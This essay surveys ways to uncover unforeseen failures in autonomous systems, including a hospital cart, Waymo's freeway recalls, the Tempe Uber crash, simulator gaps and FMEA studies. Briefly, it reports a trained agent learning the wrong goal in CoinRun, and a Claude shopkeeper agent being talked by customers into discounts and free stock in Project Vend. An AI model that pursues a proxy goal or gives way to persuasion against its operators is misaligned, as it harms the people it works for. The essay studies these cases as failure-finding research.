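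A team that skipped the third step would design a car for alleys. The step also gives people a question they are good at answering. "When does a suburb look like this?" gives them a picture to match against their memories, a starting point that "What could go wrong in a suburb?" lacks. This explanation is a guess about how memory works, and Marron and colleagues offer no experiment to support it.

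### The cart on a factory floor

Their other example is a hospital delivery robot, which they suggest imagining on a factory floor or in a plant yard. Here are seven conditions the cart might meet in a factory:

| On the factory floor | How the cart would fail | When the hospital is like this |
|---|---|---|
| Other robots' lasers cross the aisles | Stray light blinds the scanner | Another company's robot starts cleaning the wards |
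| Oil makes the floor slippery | The wheels spin, and the cart overestimates how far it has gone | A cleaner has just mopped, or a drip bag has leaked |
| A loading dock ends in a drop | The laser scans level with the floor, so a missing floor registers as free space | A lift stops below floor level, or the door to the stairs stands open |
| Forklifts cannot stop quickly | The cart detects one, stops, and stands in its path | Staff run down the corridor pushing a patient in a bed |
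| Workers wedge doors open all day | The cart waits for a signal that the door has opened, which never comes | The cleaners prop open the fire doors at two in the morning |
| A crane lowers a load from above | No sensor points upwards | Never |
| Sparks from a grinder land on the cart | The plastic drawers melt | Never |

Five findings remain after the third step. The missing floor may be the most valuable. A guideword table starts from the functions that the cart is supposed to have, and detecting the end of the floor was never one of them. A harder environment starts from the surroundings, so it can expose a function that the designers left out. The forklift is also useful because many designs assume that stopping is safe when the machine is uncertain, and a forklift or a running nurse makes that assumption false.

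The fire doors appear here even though the guideword table missed them, but this proves little because whoever wrote the example already knew about them. A real team would need a forklift driver for the first two steps and the night porter for the third.

Once they have a working prototype, the designers could rent part of a factory for a week. They should add difficulties one at a time before combining them. If the cart faces forklifts, oil and lasers together on its first day and fails, they won't know which one caused the failure.

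### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo made a real transfer on a far larger scale when it moved its robotaxis from city streets to freeways. It did this to sell rides, not to look for failures, so freeways became part of the cars' intended environment. The result still shows what a change of setting can uncover.

Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* recounts that the cars had also carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year. Waymo had tested them over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and in simulation it varied the weather and the behaviour of other drivers.

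Problems appeared within six months. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, lists 13 events. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

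Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the report, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These two causes may have acted together or separately. Waymo updated the software to recognise the zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) announced the return of freeway rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles on July 30.

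The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. In early November, three of them drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to November 5, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) relies on the recall documents, which list 11 events from October 1 onwards and date the last three to November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the incident in the previous week, which fits November 9 better. If that date is right, the cars entered the closure after Waymo's software update of November 6.

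A day after Burlingame, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order covered the company's DMV permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

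Two more recalls followed on November 19, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. The recall over closed freeway lanes has no software remedy yet, so the cars stay off freeways. The other recall, over intersections where a person directs traffic, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on November 6.

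### Two accounts of the same events

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrections. Before the cars return, the DMV wants Waymo to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for their return.

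Waymo described the episodes to reporters as "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt at Burlingame and no vehicles collided. It also says its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over all the miles they have carried passengers without a human driver.

Both accounts could be accurate, because they measure different things. Crash statistics exclude incursions that end without a crash, however close the car came to a worker. A low crash rate also doesn't disprove the DMV's complaint that the problem persisted, because a failure can be rare per mile and still remain after every attempt to repair it.

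The published counts weakly support the DMV on that point. The first 13 events fell within 38 days, and the 11 events in the autumn fell within 40. Waymo has more cars now, and the recall documents do not give the miles driven on freeways, so they do not show whether the June update lowered the rate, only that it did not bring the rate close to zero.

The failures were also less varied than one would expect from the counts. Twelve of the first 13 events happened on two days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car fails to handle a closure, later cars may well fail there too. The 13 events may therefore have involved only three or four construction zones.

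### What the freeway revealed

Freeway roadworks were a foreseeable hazard for Waymo's robotaxis. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways" and concludes that the service was not ready. The first claim is hard to dispute. A team imagining the move from streets to freeways would have listed roadworks in the first ten minutes, and the crews in Phoenix had planned their closures in advance and put up signs.

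Freeway driving probably did reveal how the software ranked one danger against another. On a city street, a car that cannot interpret some cones can slow to walking pace or stop. On a freeway, stopping in a live lane is dangerous too, so the software has to rank the dangers, and Waymo admitted in its filing that the ranking was wrong. In another recall from the same spring, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In both cases the car kept moving when it should not have, perhaps because its designers had made it less likely to stop in fast traffic.

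It is less clear why the problem wasn't found and fixed during years of supervised freeway driving. A specialist at the wheel takes over when a car heads for a row of cones, so testers don't see what the car would have done next. A small test fleet also encounters fewer closures than a large commercial one. Or the testers may have seen the failure and wrongly believed they had fixed it.

That last possibility matters because Waymo has had the same experience elsewhere. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. A search technique can find a failure, but the designers still have to fix the cause rather than the particular case. As a precaution, they can develop the fix on some of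 the incidents and test it on others. With so few construction zones, Waymo could have developed its fix on the Phoenix closures, tested it on the Bay Area ones, and then staged new ones on a closed course. Its reports do not describe how it checked the update in that much detail.

The published record also does not show a third step, checking whether the same problem could occur on city streets. The report does not discuss them, and the June recall covers only cars that can drive on freeways without a human. But a car on a street may also have to choose between a closed lane and some other danger, for example when a lorry reverses towards it beside a trench that workers have fenced off with cones. This possibility was worth checking because Waymo's street service continued throughout.

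### Programs that learned something else

A freeway differs from a street in dozens of ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. In a video game, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, in which a character runs from left to right past pits and monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

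The researchers then moved the coin. The program still jumped over the pits and dodged the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

This result strengthens the case for changing the setting. In the formula for the length of a trial, a longer trial makes up for a difficulty being rare. Here r was zero, because a program that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level behave identically on the original levels. No amount of testing on those levels would have revealed the fault.

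But the new levels were not really harder. In another of the paper's experiments, the program needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, which ought to make the game easier, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need. A tester who looked only for harder settings might never have tried this one. It may be better to look for conditions that always go together in the intended environment, such as the coin and the end of the level, and then find a setting that separates them. With the cart, for example, anyone who badges open a drawer in the designers' trials may always be a nurse about to take medicine from it.

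CoinRun is also a more encouraging example of repair than Waymo. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the program missed it much less often. But they knew exactly which condition to vary and could generate as many new levels as they liked.

The experiment is four years old and used a small program that could only play games. More recent trials have moved language-model agents from a simulation into a real business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The best model finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task. A formula determined how much the simulated customers bought, and they never spoke to the model.

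Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, then had one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop lost money. Customers could now message the agent, and they talked it into discounts and free goods. When someone jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, the agent stocked a range of metal cubes and sold them below cost. Later that year, *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of the agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

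The comparison is loose because the office trial used a newer model than the one that did best in the original simulation, but the main difficulty was clearly that customers could argue. The same weakness showed up faster in the newsroom, which is full of people who persuade others for a living, than in the office, where only a few people enjoy testing a shopkeeper. It was easy to predict that customers would haggle, but probably harder to foresee how far the agent would give way.

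### Harder in one respect, easier in another

Environments usually differ in more than one kind of difficulty, so they can't simply be ranked from easier to harder. According to an article on Newswav, a freeway is less complicated than a city street because it has fewer pedestrians and intersections, and its main difficulty is speed. A car could drive perfectly on freeways for a year and still be unprepared for a child who steps out between parked cars. Freeway driving also would not have exposed the weakness behind the November recall, which involved officers directing traffic at intersections.

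The factory has the same limitation. Its workers are alert, trained adults who expect machines, while a hospital has confused patients, young children, and people attached to drip stands by tubes that trail across the floor. A month in the factory without accidents would show that the cart copes with forklifts, but it would be very weak evidence about how the cart copes with patients. The designers would do better to test it in several settings, each chosen for one difficulty, such as an airport for its crowds with luggage and a nursery school for children who run without looking.

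Irrelevant failures are a fairly small problem on paper, because the third step removes them in minutes. The greater danger is that it also removes relevant ones. The table excludes sparks because nobody grinds metal on a ward, but a contractor replacing pipes may well cut one in a corridor at night when the cart is due to pass. A maintenance engineer would have put that row back. Designers who apply the third step by themselves rely on the same picture of the hospital that led them to overlook things in the first place.

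Even a relevant finding can lead to a bad repair. Suppose the designers teach the cart to reverse out of the way of anything heavy and fast. It will clear a path for the running staff, but it may also back into a patient with a walking frame. The designers also need to test the repair in the ordinary corridor, because it affects the cart's behavior all year even if the problem it fixes happens only twice a year.

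A failure rate measured in the harder setting cannot simply be carried back, either. The designers have to allow for how often the difficulty occurs in each place:

expected failures per year = encounters per year in the hospital × share of encounters that end in failure

Suppose the cart lost its position on 3 of 50 oily patches in the factory, or 6%. If it meets 20 wet patches a year on its hospital route, it should get lost about 1.2 times a year. This assumes a mopped floor is as slippery as an oily one, which it probably isn't, so the hospital would want to test the cart on a few of its own wet floors.

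The most serious objection to real transfer is ethical, and it applies when the harder setting is a public place. The construction workers near Burlingame had not agreed to help find out what Waymo's software would do. The company has gone back to testing with a specialist at the wheel, which is slower and hides some of what the car would do unaided, but puts other people at much less risk. The equivalent for the cart is a person who walks beside it with a hand on the stop button. In a factory full of forklifts, that person will need to watch the forklifts as well as the cart.

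## Studying what the simulator leaves out

In a simulator, collisions hurt no one, and nobody has to walk beside the cart with a hand on the stop button. Engineers mostly use simulators to check whether a machine passes tests they have already written, or to search automatically for runs that break a stated rule. Simulators can also help them find failures that no test or rule covers.

Programmers choose what a hand-built simulator includes. If the simulator for an autonomous hospital cart has code for patients, beds and lifts but none for dogs, no simulated run has tested how the cart behaves near a dog. The programmers may have forgotten about dogs, thought them unimportant, or lacked the week it takes to animate one. Because the simulator's contents are finite and written down, a newcomer could list them in a day or two and compare the list with a real ward. This is easier than thinking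 of everything that could go wrong in a hospital.

The weakness of this idea is that every simulator leaves out nearly every real-world detail, such as the smell of disinfectant or the nurses' names, and most omissions are harmless. The designers need a way to pick out the ones that matter.

### Runs that nobody specified

Developers can start with the runs the simulator already produces. Marron and colleagues suggest examining these for emergent properties, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed but that arises from the parts acting together. They don't explain how to choose which runs to examine when there are 100,000, too many for anyone to watch.

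Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, propose a way to choose. Many machines switch between operating modes, and the order in which a run passes through them is its mode sequence. An ordinary delivery by the cart might go: drive, wait for lift, ride, drive, unlock, lock, drive. In a rare run, "unlock" might be followed directly by "drive", which means that the cart left with an open drawer. A designer who had never thought of writing a rule against this would recognise the problem at once. Wehbe and Bak suppose that the rarest sequences are often the most interesting ones, and their program looks for as many different sequences as possible:

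1. It picks a point, which is one setting of all the inputs that can vary, such as the cart's starting position and the moment a visitor steps out. It runs the simulator and records the mode sequence.
2. It groups the points that gave the same sequence and draws the smallest shape without dents around each group. With two inputs, this is like stretching a rubber band around pins on a board.
3. It assumes that every other point inside a shape would give the same sequence, and skips those points.
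4. It picks the next point outside all the shapes, preferably as far from them as it can, and repeats the process until it has used up its allowance of runs.

An engineer then reviews the unusual runs by hand. Here are four of the results, most of them averages over ten trials:

| Simulated system | Different sequences found | Runs needed by the program | Runs needed by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
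| Gearbox whose parts bounce off each other until they mesh | 30 | 516 | 4,358 |
| Car with automatic transmission | 17 | 232 | 531 |
| Object moving across a grid | 57 | 2,000 | 72,134 |
| Artificial problem with five inputs | 69 | 1,000 | 354,346 |

The last two rows make the method look better than it is. Wehbe and Bak built the artificial problem so that the assumption in step 3 always holds. Of the 16 grids they tried, the table shows the one with the largest gain, about 36-fold, while the median gain was about 3.6-fold. The car is a doubtful example of searching without rules, because its "sequence" was a list of which of 13 safety requirements each run had met.

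A more basic gap is that Wehbe and Bak counted new sequences but did not ask designers which ones mattered. A new pattern of bounces in a gearbox, for example, may not interest them. The assumption in step 3 can also hide a failure. If the cart stops properly for a visitor who steps out two seconds or four seconds after it leaves the lift, the program may never try three seconds, when the cart is loading the map of the new floor. To guard against this, Wehbe and Bak suggest occasionally sampling inside the shapes.

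The designers also choose the modes. A cart that catches a patient's drip tube and drags it along stays in "drive" the whole time, so its sequence of modes looks ordinary. The designers could add a mode for "motor working unusually hard", but only if they thought of it. Inspection also cannot reveal an event that the simulator cannot produce.

### What looks too regular

Designers can look for those events by following up whatever seems artificial in the simulation. Marron and colleagues noticed that simulated pedestrians hardly vary, which led them to think of the street juggler and a drunken brawl outside a bar. A juggler stands in the road on purpose, throws objects that the car may track as separate obstacles, and walks between the cars to collect money. In a brawl, people fall into the road and move in directions that no model of walking predicts.

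Marron and colleagues recommend this analysis whether or not the simulator can recreate the event. That seems right, because animating a convincing brawl could take months, but the team can decide in an hour that a car should keep its distance from a crowd that isn't moving on, and then hire actors to test the rule on a closed course. A team that considered only what its simulator could show would miss every failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

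It still takes a leap of imagination to get from "the pedestrians hardly vary" to "a juggler". A procedure can break the leap into smaller steps:

1. List what the simulator contains under four headings: actors, physics, sensors and timing. Note the range of values that each item can take.
2. Record the same things in the real place and compare the ranges.
3. Write a scenario for each shortfall, and drop the ones that could not affect what the machine senses or does.

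*SafeGen* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous traffic scenes, names three common limitations of driving simulators: synthetic textures, simplified sensor faults and a fixed set of manoeuvres. These are a good start to a list of what a simulator leaves out.

For the cart, the hospital could fit the same sensors and radio to an ordinary trolley, and have porters push it along the route for a week. The comparison might look like this, with invented figures:

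| Heading | In the simulator | In the recordings | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | People walk at 1.0 to 1.6 metres per second and step around the cart | Speeds range from 0.2 to 4 metres per second, and one child climbs onto the trolley | A child rides the cart into the lift |
| Actors | Each person is a single upright shape | Patients push drip stands, to which a tube connects them | The cart drives between a patient and the stand |
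| Physics | The cart always weighs the same | The load varies by 50 kilograms | A full cart takes too long to stop for a running nurse |
| Sensors | Laser errors are small and random | Polished steel lift doors reflect the beam, so they seem to be several metres further away | The cart drives into the closed doors |
| Timing | Doors answer the radio within 0.2 seconds | Twelve answers take more than 15 seconds | The cart receives the message "open" as the door is closing |

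A simple measure of each shortfall is

missing share = observations outside the simulator's range ÷ all observations

If 260 of 2,000 passers-by walked slower or faster than any simulated person, the simulator leaves out the walking speeds of 13% of them. The one child who climbed onto the trolley makes up only 0.05%. The 13% is a good reason to correct the simulator, but the child is the more urgent scenario, so the team should rank the gaps by possible harm as well as by how common they are.

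Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF’s Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, automate part of this for cars. They record traffic at an intersection and work out the distributions of quantities such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane. An algorithm then searches for scenarios that are dangerous and unexpected but still fairly probable. This only covers quantities that somebody has chosen to measure. The tube between a patient and a drip stand would not appear in the data until somebody noticed it, so a person should watch the recordings too. The trolley also has to go out at night to encounter the propped-open fire doors.

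### A simulated worker who makes mistakes

People are usually the most simplified part of a robot simulation. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) tried to fill this gap in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*. In their simulated workshop, a worker fetches parts for a robot arm, and a small mobile robot takes the finished parts away. The worker's proper routine has six steps: walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for the mobile robot to pass, walk back, put the part down, and wait again.

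The routine uses four kinds of action, so there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences of six. The researchers removed sequences that make no sense, such as putting down a part before picking it up, which left 266. They ranked the rest by how many basic mistakes separate each one from the proper routine. A basic mistake is adding, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring actions. The worker's walking speed and where the part goes on the table could also vary.

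The program scored the danger at every moment of a run:

- 0 if the robot moves slower than a chosen speed
- e^(−d) if it moves faster without touching the worker, where d is the distance between them
- 1 + F ÷ F_max if it moves faster and touches the worker, where F is the force of the contact and F_max is the limit for that part of the body

A score above 1.7, meaning contact at more than 70% of the permitted force, counted as a hazard. The program first ran sequences at normal speed, starting with those closest to the proper routine. It then adjusted the speed and the position of the part in the highest-scoring sequences to make them worse.

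Huck and his co-authors planted safety flaws in the workshop and ran each kind of search ten times. With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, while random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, the guided search had no advantage (16.9 compared with 17.2), although the sequences it found were closer to the proper routine and so perhaps more likely to happen. A second version of the guided search, which chose sequences partly by chance, did worse than random search with both 300 and 500 runs.

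The danger score may explain less of the gain at 500 runs than it seems to. With that many runs, the guided search could try all 266 sequences once and have 234 runs left. Random search repeats some sequences, and in 500 draws it would miss about 40 of the 266. Nobody compared the program with a search that tried every sequence first and then varied the speeds at random.

The list of basic mistakes would be useful even without the program. Suppose a nurse at the cart is supposed to badge in, open the drawer, take the medicine, close the drawer and leave. If she leaves out the fourth step, the drawer stays open. If she adds a step, such as answering a colleague's question, the drawer may lock before she has taken the medicine.

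Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated worker is still too simple, because he never strays from his walking path. He is also the only person in the workshop. Anyone who applied the procedure to this simulator would quickly notice that it lacks a second worker who walks over to chat.

### The crossing in Tempe

Software inside a vehicle can be read the same way. A self-driving car has to predict where everything around it will go, so its software includes a small simulator of other road users. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, describes this part of Uber's software in detail.

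The software predicted an object's path from its past movement and from a goal that depended on its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. It could assign a goal to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but not to a pedestrian anywhere else, including one crossing the road between crosswalks.

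Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, and the car approached at about 45 miles per hour. The missing goal need not have been fatal, because the software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement. But to do that it had to keep classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, and each time it changed her class, it discarded the record of her movement. It recognised a bicycle in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, though some accounts mistakenly say it recognised a pedestrian then.

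The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing one, so the missing goal is only part of the explanation. But people at Uber had the information they needed to find it. Test operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times. Anyone who compared the software's list of goals with the training course would quickly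 have found the missing goal. Uber may even have known about it and relied on the operators to make up for it.

After the crash, Uber added crossing between crosswalks as a possible goal for pedestrians and made the software keep an object's past movement when its class changed. It then simulated the crash with the new software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian, because Uber had repaired it with this scenario in mind.

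Adding such pedestrians to a simulator before the crash might not have been enough, either. Some simulators give the planning software objects that are already correctly labelled. In such a simulator, Herzberg would have been labelled a pedestrian throughout, and the fault in handling changes of class would have stayed hidden. The procedure therefore needs a separate heading for sensors. In a simulator with realistic sensor errors, a search for rare sequences might have found an object that changed class several times in a few seconds, provided the engineers recorded the classes as modes.

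### Simulators that learn from video

The newest driving simulators learn from recordings, so nobody programs each pedestrian. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and laser scanner readings. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this lets the simulator produce situations that its cars have never recorded. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a flooded street with floating furniture. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the car's sensors would have recorded.

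These abilities should remove many of the simplifications that *SafeGen* lists, and people in videos vary more than people in most hand-built simulators. But engineers still have to think of a scene, such as an encounter with an elephant, before they can generate it. None of Waymo's captions describes a freeway lane closed with cones, and its cars began driving into such lanes two months later. The company may well have simulated many of these closures but chosen more striking scenes, such as a tornado, for publicity. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, points out that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard.

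Learned simulators also leave things out. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found a serious omission in the usual collections of driving videos, which contain almost no crashes, partly because the people who record them are careful drivers who brake in time. A model trained on these videos learns from many dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end well.

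The researchers gave two such models, Vista and GEM, a frame from half a second before impact in each of 100 dashcam videos of real collisions, along with the path the camera car had followed. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the camera car left its assigned path or the gap between the vehicles never closed. In others, the second vehicle swerved or accelerated away, and in one a van vanished. A new model also trained on accident videos generated the collision in 86 scenes.

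The new model had an advantage because the test videos came from the same collection as its training videos. It might have learned that footage of this kind usually ends in a crash. The researchers checked this with 50 uneventful clips from the same collection. The model generated a false collision in only 8% of them, so it was responding to the situation on the road.

They also tested how the difference affects a car that uses such a model to choose its actions. They moved a dummy across the path of a real van and had each model generate what would follow if the van braked or kept going. Once the dummy had started to cross, the choice based on the new model was always to brake, compared with only 30% of the time for Vista. The test had just six trials, all at low speed, but a simulator that turns crashes into near misses is a poor place to look for failures.

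### Reading a learned simulator

Omissions are probably harder to find in a learned simulator than in a hand-built one. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers build a traditional simulator from separate parts, such as a model of a sensor, and can check each part against physics or recordings, whereas a learned simulator has no such parts to check. The paper adds that a learned simulator's limits depend on its training data, and that it is reliable only for actions that the drivers in the recordings often took. When a self-driving car tries something those drivers rarely did, nobody has checked whether the simulator's response is realistic.

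Realistic pictures can make it harder to notice that a simulator ignores what the car does. Oefinger and co-authors compared Vista with a newer model, Epona, on 400 clips. Vista's videos looked more like real ones on two standard measures, so an engineer choosing by picture quality would have picked it. But when the researchers commanded a particular manoeuvre, such as a turn, Vista carried it out only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona. Choosing among the eight manoeuvres at random would give 12.5%.

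Oefinger and colleagues go too far in calling the gap between a generative simulator and reality immeasurable because the simulator produces futures that nobody has recorded. The Wisconsin researchers measured part of the gap by starting from events whose endings they knew. Training data can also give clues, much as a programmer's list does. Anyone who knew that the training videos contained almost no crashes could have guessed that the simulator would be bad at producing crashes.

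Some learned systems may also keep a partial list of what they represent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that explicitly represents objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, alongside learned representations. Engineers could presumably count each kind of road user in thousands of generated scenes and compare the counts with those from real streets. *WM-Cov* (2026) warns that generative simulators also produce duplicates, unrealistic movements and scenes that contradict the map, so engineers would have to remove these scenes first.

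Before the hospital buys a learned simulator of its corridors, it should ask where the training recordings came from. If they came from trials in which somebody walked beside the cart and always pressed the stop button in time, the simulator may have learned that carts never touch people. The engineers can check this by pushing a dummy into the cart's path fifty times, cutting each recording half a second before contact, and having the simulator continue it to see whether it predicts the contact. But they can only design such a test for an omission they already suspect. With a hand-built simulator, someone reading the list of actors may notice that it contains no dogs without having thought about dogs before.

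## How many real failures do experts foresee?

By the time the hospital cart is ready for the wards, its designers will have a long list of ways it could fail. Advocates of structured analysis expect a good team's list to contain most of the failures that matter. In *Prevention is better*, Goodrum and Varkey (2017) argue that engineers have tried and tested failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and that hospitals should use it more. Critics think a list can look complete to everyone who reads it and still leave out failures that happen every month.

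The best measurements come from hospitals, where researchers have compared the failures that staff listed with the incidents that staff reported. The method and the mix of people are similar for autonomous systems, but the results may not carry over. Designers of a new robot may well foresee less, because the hospital teams analysed work they did every day, whereas nobody has years of experience with a robot that is still being designed. But a robot's failures may also be easier to foresee, because it runs the same software on every trip and its designers can read the specification, whereas most of the hospital failures were human slips, which vary widely. The hospital figures probably show how well competent people foresee failures in a familiar process, and they aren't a forecast for autonomous systems.

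### Lists compared with incident reports

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, two teams at two English teaching hospitals used FMEA in 2009 to list possible failures in prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then collected reports of incidents with these drugs from January 2006 to January 2009. After they excluded cases that the analysis did not cover, such as children and dialysis patients, 22 incidents remained. The teams had listed the type of failure that occurred in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

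All nine are easy to think of. For example, nurses know that patients miss doses, and a team that applied the guideword "no" to "give the dose" would list this right away. The incidents had also already happened when the teams met, so some members may have heard about them. The researchers invited 56 colleagues to check the finished lists, but only three replied. One of them pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

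With only 22 incidents, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, but three studies of cancer radiotherapy give similar figures.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, studied lung cancer treatment at a British centre. A physicist drafted 34 failure modes, and the full team of seven removed two and added four, for a total of 36. The whole exercise took about 30 hours of staff time. Over two years, the centre treated 750 patients and staff reported 38 incidents. The list did not anticipate 13 of them:

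- six delays
- three problems with appointment times
- two weekly images that nobody took
- one patient whom nobody told about a change in the aim of the treatment
- one software fault that produced a plan the treatment machine could not deliver

The manufacturer called the software fault rare and unpredictable, and it is the only one of the 13 that looks like an event nobody could have imagined. The staff already knew about delays and missed appointments but had not thought of them as failures to list.

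In *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) examined how staff plan a precise, high-dose form of radiotherapy. Their team listed 63 failure modes but left out 13 (39%) of the 33 relevant near misses recorded in a reporting system over two and a half years. The paper gives the proportion missed as 17%, because it divides the 13 by the 76 failures that were either listed or reported. But nobody had reported 43 of those 76, so 39% better measures the share of real failures the team overlooked.

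In these comparisons, the incidents generally came before the list, or the order is unclear. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, instead started with a list of 23 failure modes that staff at a German university hospital had identified in ordinary radiotherapy. The researchers then set up reporting screens with a button for each failure mode and another for anything new. In 15 months, staff sent 304 reports, of which 133 concerned failures that could expose a patient to unintended radiation. The original list covered five of the six relevant adverse events, but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses. The hospital derived 16 more failure modes from the reports that did not fit the list.

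One of the 16 begins when a clerk mistypes a returning patient's date of birth, fails to find the old record and creates a new one. Doctors may then not notice that the patient has had radiation before. Staff reported this seven times.

| Study | Failure modes listed beforehand | Incidents compared | Incidents of a listed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* | not stated | 22 | 13 (59%) |
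| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 37 | 22 (59%) |

(The paper by Kornek and colleagues quotes Yang's result the wrong way round, as 13 of 33 near misses found.)

### What the three-fifths means

The four figures are close together, but they depend heavily on how one counts. In the German study, 91 of the 133 relevant reports (68%) matched the original list. One very common failure, a missing or mislabelled outline of a healthy organ, accounted for 68 of the 91. Without it, only 23 of the remaining 65 reports (35%) matched. If one counts kinds of failure instead of reports, 11 kinds from the original list turned up and the hospital had to add 16 more, so the list covered about 41%. However, some of those 16 are failures that a safety officer inferred from a report and nobody saw happen.

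Counting foreseen failures by kind is probably more useful to designers than counting them by report, because each kind needs its own fix. A high count by report may only mean that the team foresaw one frequent kind of failure.

The result also depends on how broadly the team words its entries. Gilmore and Rowbottom note that their single entry for an undeliverable treatment plan covers many mistakes. That may be why their list matched more incidents than Yang's with just over half as many entries. A list whose only entry was "something goes wrong with the treatment" would have a recall of 100% but would be useless.

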